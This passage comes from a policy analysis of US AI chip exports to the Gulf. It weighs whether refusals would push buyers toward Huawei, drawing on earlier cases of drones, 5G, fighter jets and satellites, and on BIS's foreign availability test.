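McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. McGuire thinks the United States is more likely to create a Chinese competitor in the Gulf by selling chips to China than by refusing to sell them to the Gulf. With enough Nvidia chips at home, China could export its own chips or build subsidised data centres abroad. H200 sales to China have so far been too small to have that effect.

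### Would selling keep China out?

The backfill argument also depends on the assumption that American chips would keep the Gulf away from China. Sacks hoped they would "box out China from the Middle East". Leber doubts they would, because the Gulf states' imports from China have nearly tripled since 2008, while those from the United States stopped growing around 2012. Chinese companies sell the Gulf goods ranging from cars to telecoms equipment at prices American companies can't match, and a chip deal wouldn't change that.

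China can also win Gulf users without selling chips. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that cheap, open Chinese models may be hard to counter with a US policy based on chips. For example, a Saudi company can run DeepSeek on Nvidia machines that Washington approved, so its staff and customers would be using Chinese AI even though the United States had won the hardware sale.

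### What each side would have to show

Supporters of the backfill argument would have to show that a refused buyer ordered Chinese chips it wouldn't otherwise have bought, that Huawei could deliver them, and that Huawei gained more from the sale than from supplying a Chinese customer. No Gulf case meets even the first condition. G42 and Humain waited six months for American approval in 2025 without ordering from Huawei, but they expected to get approval. A permanent refusal would be a much better test, but Washington hasn't given one to any large Gulf company.

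Opponents would have to show that China's shortage will outlast the refusal, and that American suppliers could win back a customer that had started with Huawei. Their evidence on the shortage is strong for 2026 and 2027 but gets weaker towards the end of the decade as Chinese memory production grows. They have to rely on evidence from other industries to show that suppliers could win customers back.

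CSIS's *Export Controls* suggests that such disputes rarely end because supporters of controls argue that an export "could" cause a security problem, and opponents can't prove that it won't. The backfill argument against controls is also hard to disprove, since nobody can prove that a refusal won't someday create a rival.

### Who has moved by late 2026

US policy has changed more than the arguments for and against selling to the Gulf. The Trump administration accepted the case for selling in May 2025 and relaxed the rules for the UAE in July 2026, but in November it tightened the rules on renting to Chinese companies.

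By then the public debate had moved from Huawei's chips to the possible misuse of Nvidia's. Elizabeth Dent warns in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* that Beijing could get access to American technology in the Gulf through contractors or cloud customers, with or without the local partner's knowledge. Selling more chips doesn't address that concern.

Nvidia's own position became less certain briefly after Huang resigned on 12 November, following reports about his private life that raised security concerns. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) quoted Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but announce fewer new ones and focus more on compliance. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, as Trump had publicly urged (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated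 at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

Congress is moving the other way. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and leading members of both parties want tighter chip controls. Analysts quoted in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China chip* (2026) expect Congress and the White House to clash more openly in 2027. The dispute is mostly about China, but Gulf governments worry it could also slow their chip licences.

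Huawei has changed course as well, shelving a full expansion overseas within weeks of its Egyptian bid becoming public.

### Armed drones

Drones are the best example of backfill in the Gulf. By the early 2010s, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had watched the United States use Predators and Reapers for a decade and wanted their own armed drones. Washington turned them down. It belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries that treats large drones much like cruise missiles. Members promise to refuse most exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States made an exception for Britain but offered the UAE only an unarmed Predator, in a deal worth about $200 million.

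China wasn't a member of the regime and had two suitable aircraft, the Wing Loong and the CH-4. The UAE bought Wing Loongs, and Saudi Arabia bought both types. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 153 armed drones that China delivered to 13 countries between 2014 and 2018. The United States delivered five in the same period, all to Britain. The Chinese drones reportedly cost a few million dollars each or less, while a Reaper cost more than $15 million.

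The Chinese drones were effective enough to matter in war. In April 2018, a Wing Loong flown by the UAE reportedly killed Saleh al-Sammad, the political leader of Yemen's Houthi movement. A BBC investigation concluded that another Wing Loong, operating from a UAE-run base in Libya, had probably carried out the January 2020 strike that killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli. US refusals to sell armed drones had not kept them out of these wars, and Washington had less say over how its partners used Chinese drones than it would have had over American ones.

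Reliability was a bigger problem. Houthi forces shot down several Chinese drones over Yemen, though they also shot down American Reapers. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. The same year, a Pentagon inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq able to fully operate only one of its more than ten CH-4s.

The United States gradually gave in and loosened its limits on drone exports. The Obama administration allowed case-by-case sales of armed drones in 2015 but kept strict conditions. In April 2018 the Trump administration let manufacturers sell more of them directly to foreign governments, citing Chinese competition. In July 2020 it stopped applying the strictest missile rules to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper. That November it proposed selling the UAE 18 armed drones for about $3 billion,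 but the deal stalled along with the F-35 sale. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began treating large drones more like aircraft than missiles.

The backfill argument was right about drones, but China's early sales didn't secure the market permanently. The UAE reportedly ordered a large number of Turkish TB2 drones in 2022, and Saudi Arabia signed a major contract for the larger Turkish Akinci in 2023. These orders are evidence against Stout's prediction that first sales lead to later ones. But Huawei's customers might find it harder to switch suppliers, because they would have written software for its chips.

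### Mobile networks and fighter jets

Huawei did keep its customers in mobile networks. Leber finds that Chinese goods made up almost 80% of the Gulf states' imports of base stations between 2018 and 2023, when operators were installing 5G. American officials had urged them to avoid Huawei, but no American company made a complete 5G radio network. Chinese companies typically offered steep discounts, and the other main suppliers were Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

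Washington had no comparable product to withhold, so this wasn't a case of backfill. It does show that Gulf governments will ignore American objections when Huawei has a good product, a low price and enough factories, but of these three, its Ascend chips have at most the low price.

The UAE's abandoned purchase of F-35 stealth fighters shows that a superior American product doesn't always win the sale. The obstacles included the dispute over Huawei's mobile networks and, Leber notes, American intelligence agencies' suspicion of Chinese military activity at Abu Dhabi's main port. In December 2021, the month it suspended the F-35 talks, the UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France for about €14 billion. The Rafale isn't a stealth aircraft, and the UAE wanted it mainly to replace older French jets, but it gave the air force a modern fighter that Washington couldn't withhold.

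France gained most from that episode, and Leber finds that Gulf states looking for non-American weapons mostly buy European ones. They turn to China when the United States and its partners have all ruled out a sale, as Saudi Arabia has done for ballistic missiles since the 1980s. US allies can't offer the same alternative for powerful AI chips, because their chip designers need US licences too, so a refused Gulf buyer has far fewer choices than it had for fighters.

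### Satellites

In 1999 the United States began controlling commercial communications satellites as munitions, after American companies shared technical information with China while investigating failed rocket launches. Even sales to friendly countries then needed State Department approval. European manufacturers already made good satellites, and one, Alcatel, advertised a model without restricted American parts. According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% a decade later. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway as European companies improved.

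The UAE's Yahsat ordered its first two satellites from European companies in 2007. The US government moved most communications satellites back to ordinary export controls in 2014, and the next year the Saudi-based operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Lockheed Martin. American companies could win Gulf customers back, but only after losing business for about fifteen years.

### How similar AI chips are

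The table compares what a refused buyer could get instead. "Usable alone" means the buyer could operate the substitute without cooperation from the United States or an American company.

| American product | Main substitute | Plentiful? | Good enough? | Usable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | Chinese drones | Yes | Yes, but less reliable | Yes |
| 5G networks (no complete American product) | Huawei | Yes | Yes | Yes |
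| F-35 | French Rafale | Yes, after a wait of years | For most missions | Yes |
| Satellites | European satellites | Yes | Yes | Yes, without restricted American parts |
| AI chips for a large data centre | Huawei Ascend | No | For some inference; poor for training | Not with American tenants |
| AI chips for a ministry | Huawei Ascend | Perhaps a few thousand | For many tasks | Yes, with Huawei's help |

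In every earlier case, the buyer could get as many substitutes as it needed. An air force can also achieve a lot with ten mediocre drones, but a company needs tens of thousands of chips working together to train a leading model. American refusals are therefore much less likely to push G42 or Humain to Huawei than they were to push the UAE's air force to Chinese drones.

A ministry has small needs and no American tenants, so it is more like the drone buyer. If Washington refused it for long enough, the ministry would quite likely buy from China. But BIS could keep strict limits on large data centres without refusing the whole country. Approving small government orders quickly would remove Huawei's most plausible opening at little risk.

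### The foreign availability test

US export regulations contain a formal procedure for deciding whether a control has become pointless because buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. An exporter can use it to challenge a refused licence or to ask BIS to remove a licence requirement altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions:

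- The buyer's country can actually obtain the product.
- The product comes from a non-US source.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- Its quality is comparable, judged by its function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

Exporters rarely use the procedure. In its notice *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected just two submissions, each taking an average of 255 hours to prepare. But the procedure has led the government to lift some controls. In 1989 the Commerce Secretary ended controls on a class of personal computers for the Soviet bloc after finding that the bloc could get similar machines elsewhere. In 2015 BIS accepted that a Chinese company made plasma etching machines, which are used in chip factories, in sufficient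 quantity and of comparable quality. BIS removed the control on the American versions, but restricted many etching machines again in later rules aimed at China.

An exporter that cited competition from Huawei to win approval for AI chip sales to Saudi Arabia would face a legal obstacle. The US procedure for loosening controls on goods available from foreign suppliers applies only to goods that BIS controls for national security, and BIS controls these chips for "regional stability", a separate legal category. Congress also repealed most of the law behind the procedure in 2018. The replacement law states only that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

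If the test did apply, the evidence that Ascend chips are available would be mixed. BIS accepts trade fair displays and marketing as evidence, and Huawei showed its Atlas 950 system in Muscat in November 2026. Shipments would be stronger evidence, but Huawei has no known large ones. Its chairman's statement that the company had no plans for a full overseas expansion would also count against availability.

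Huawei is a foreign company, but the exporter would have to explain how far its chips depend on American technology. BIS would find it hard to accept the chips as a freely available alternative, because doing so would undermine its own warning that using them is probably illegal.

Whether the Ascend 950DT counts as comparable in quality would depend on which American chip the exporter wanted to sell. Its total processing performance is about 7,800, compared with 5,000 for Nvidia's A100 from 2020, so it could count as comparable to that chip. It has about half the performance of an H100 and a fifth that of a GB300, so it would almost certainly not count as comparable to the GB300.

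Quantity is the hardest condition to meet for a large order. BIS looks for evidence such as inventories and spare factory capacity, and Huawei is sold out. A small order might do better, because an exporter can challenge the refusal of a single license. Suppose BIS refused to license 1,000 H100s for a Saudi ministry and Huawei then offered the ministry 2,000 of its 950s, much as it did in Egypt. The computing power would be about the same, so the refusal would achieve little if Huawei could deliver. A successful challenge would cover only that shipment, and the regulation bars exporters from using a series of challenges to defeat the whole control.

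The president could still overrule a finding that Huawei's chips were available and keep the control for six months. He could extend it for up to another year if negotiations to end the foreign supply were making progress. In those negotiations, the United States would have to ask China to stop Huawei from exporting. If the talks failed and the chips remained available, BIS would have to drop the licence requirement for the countries concerned.
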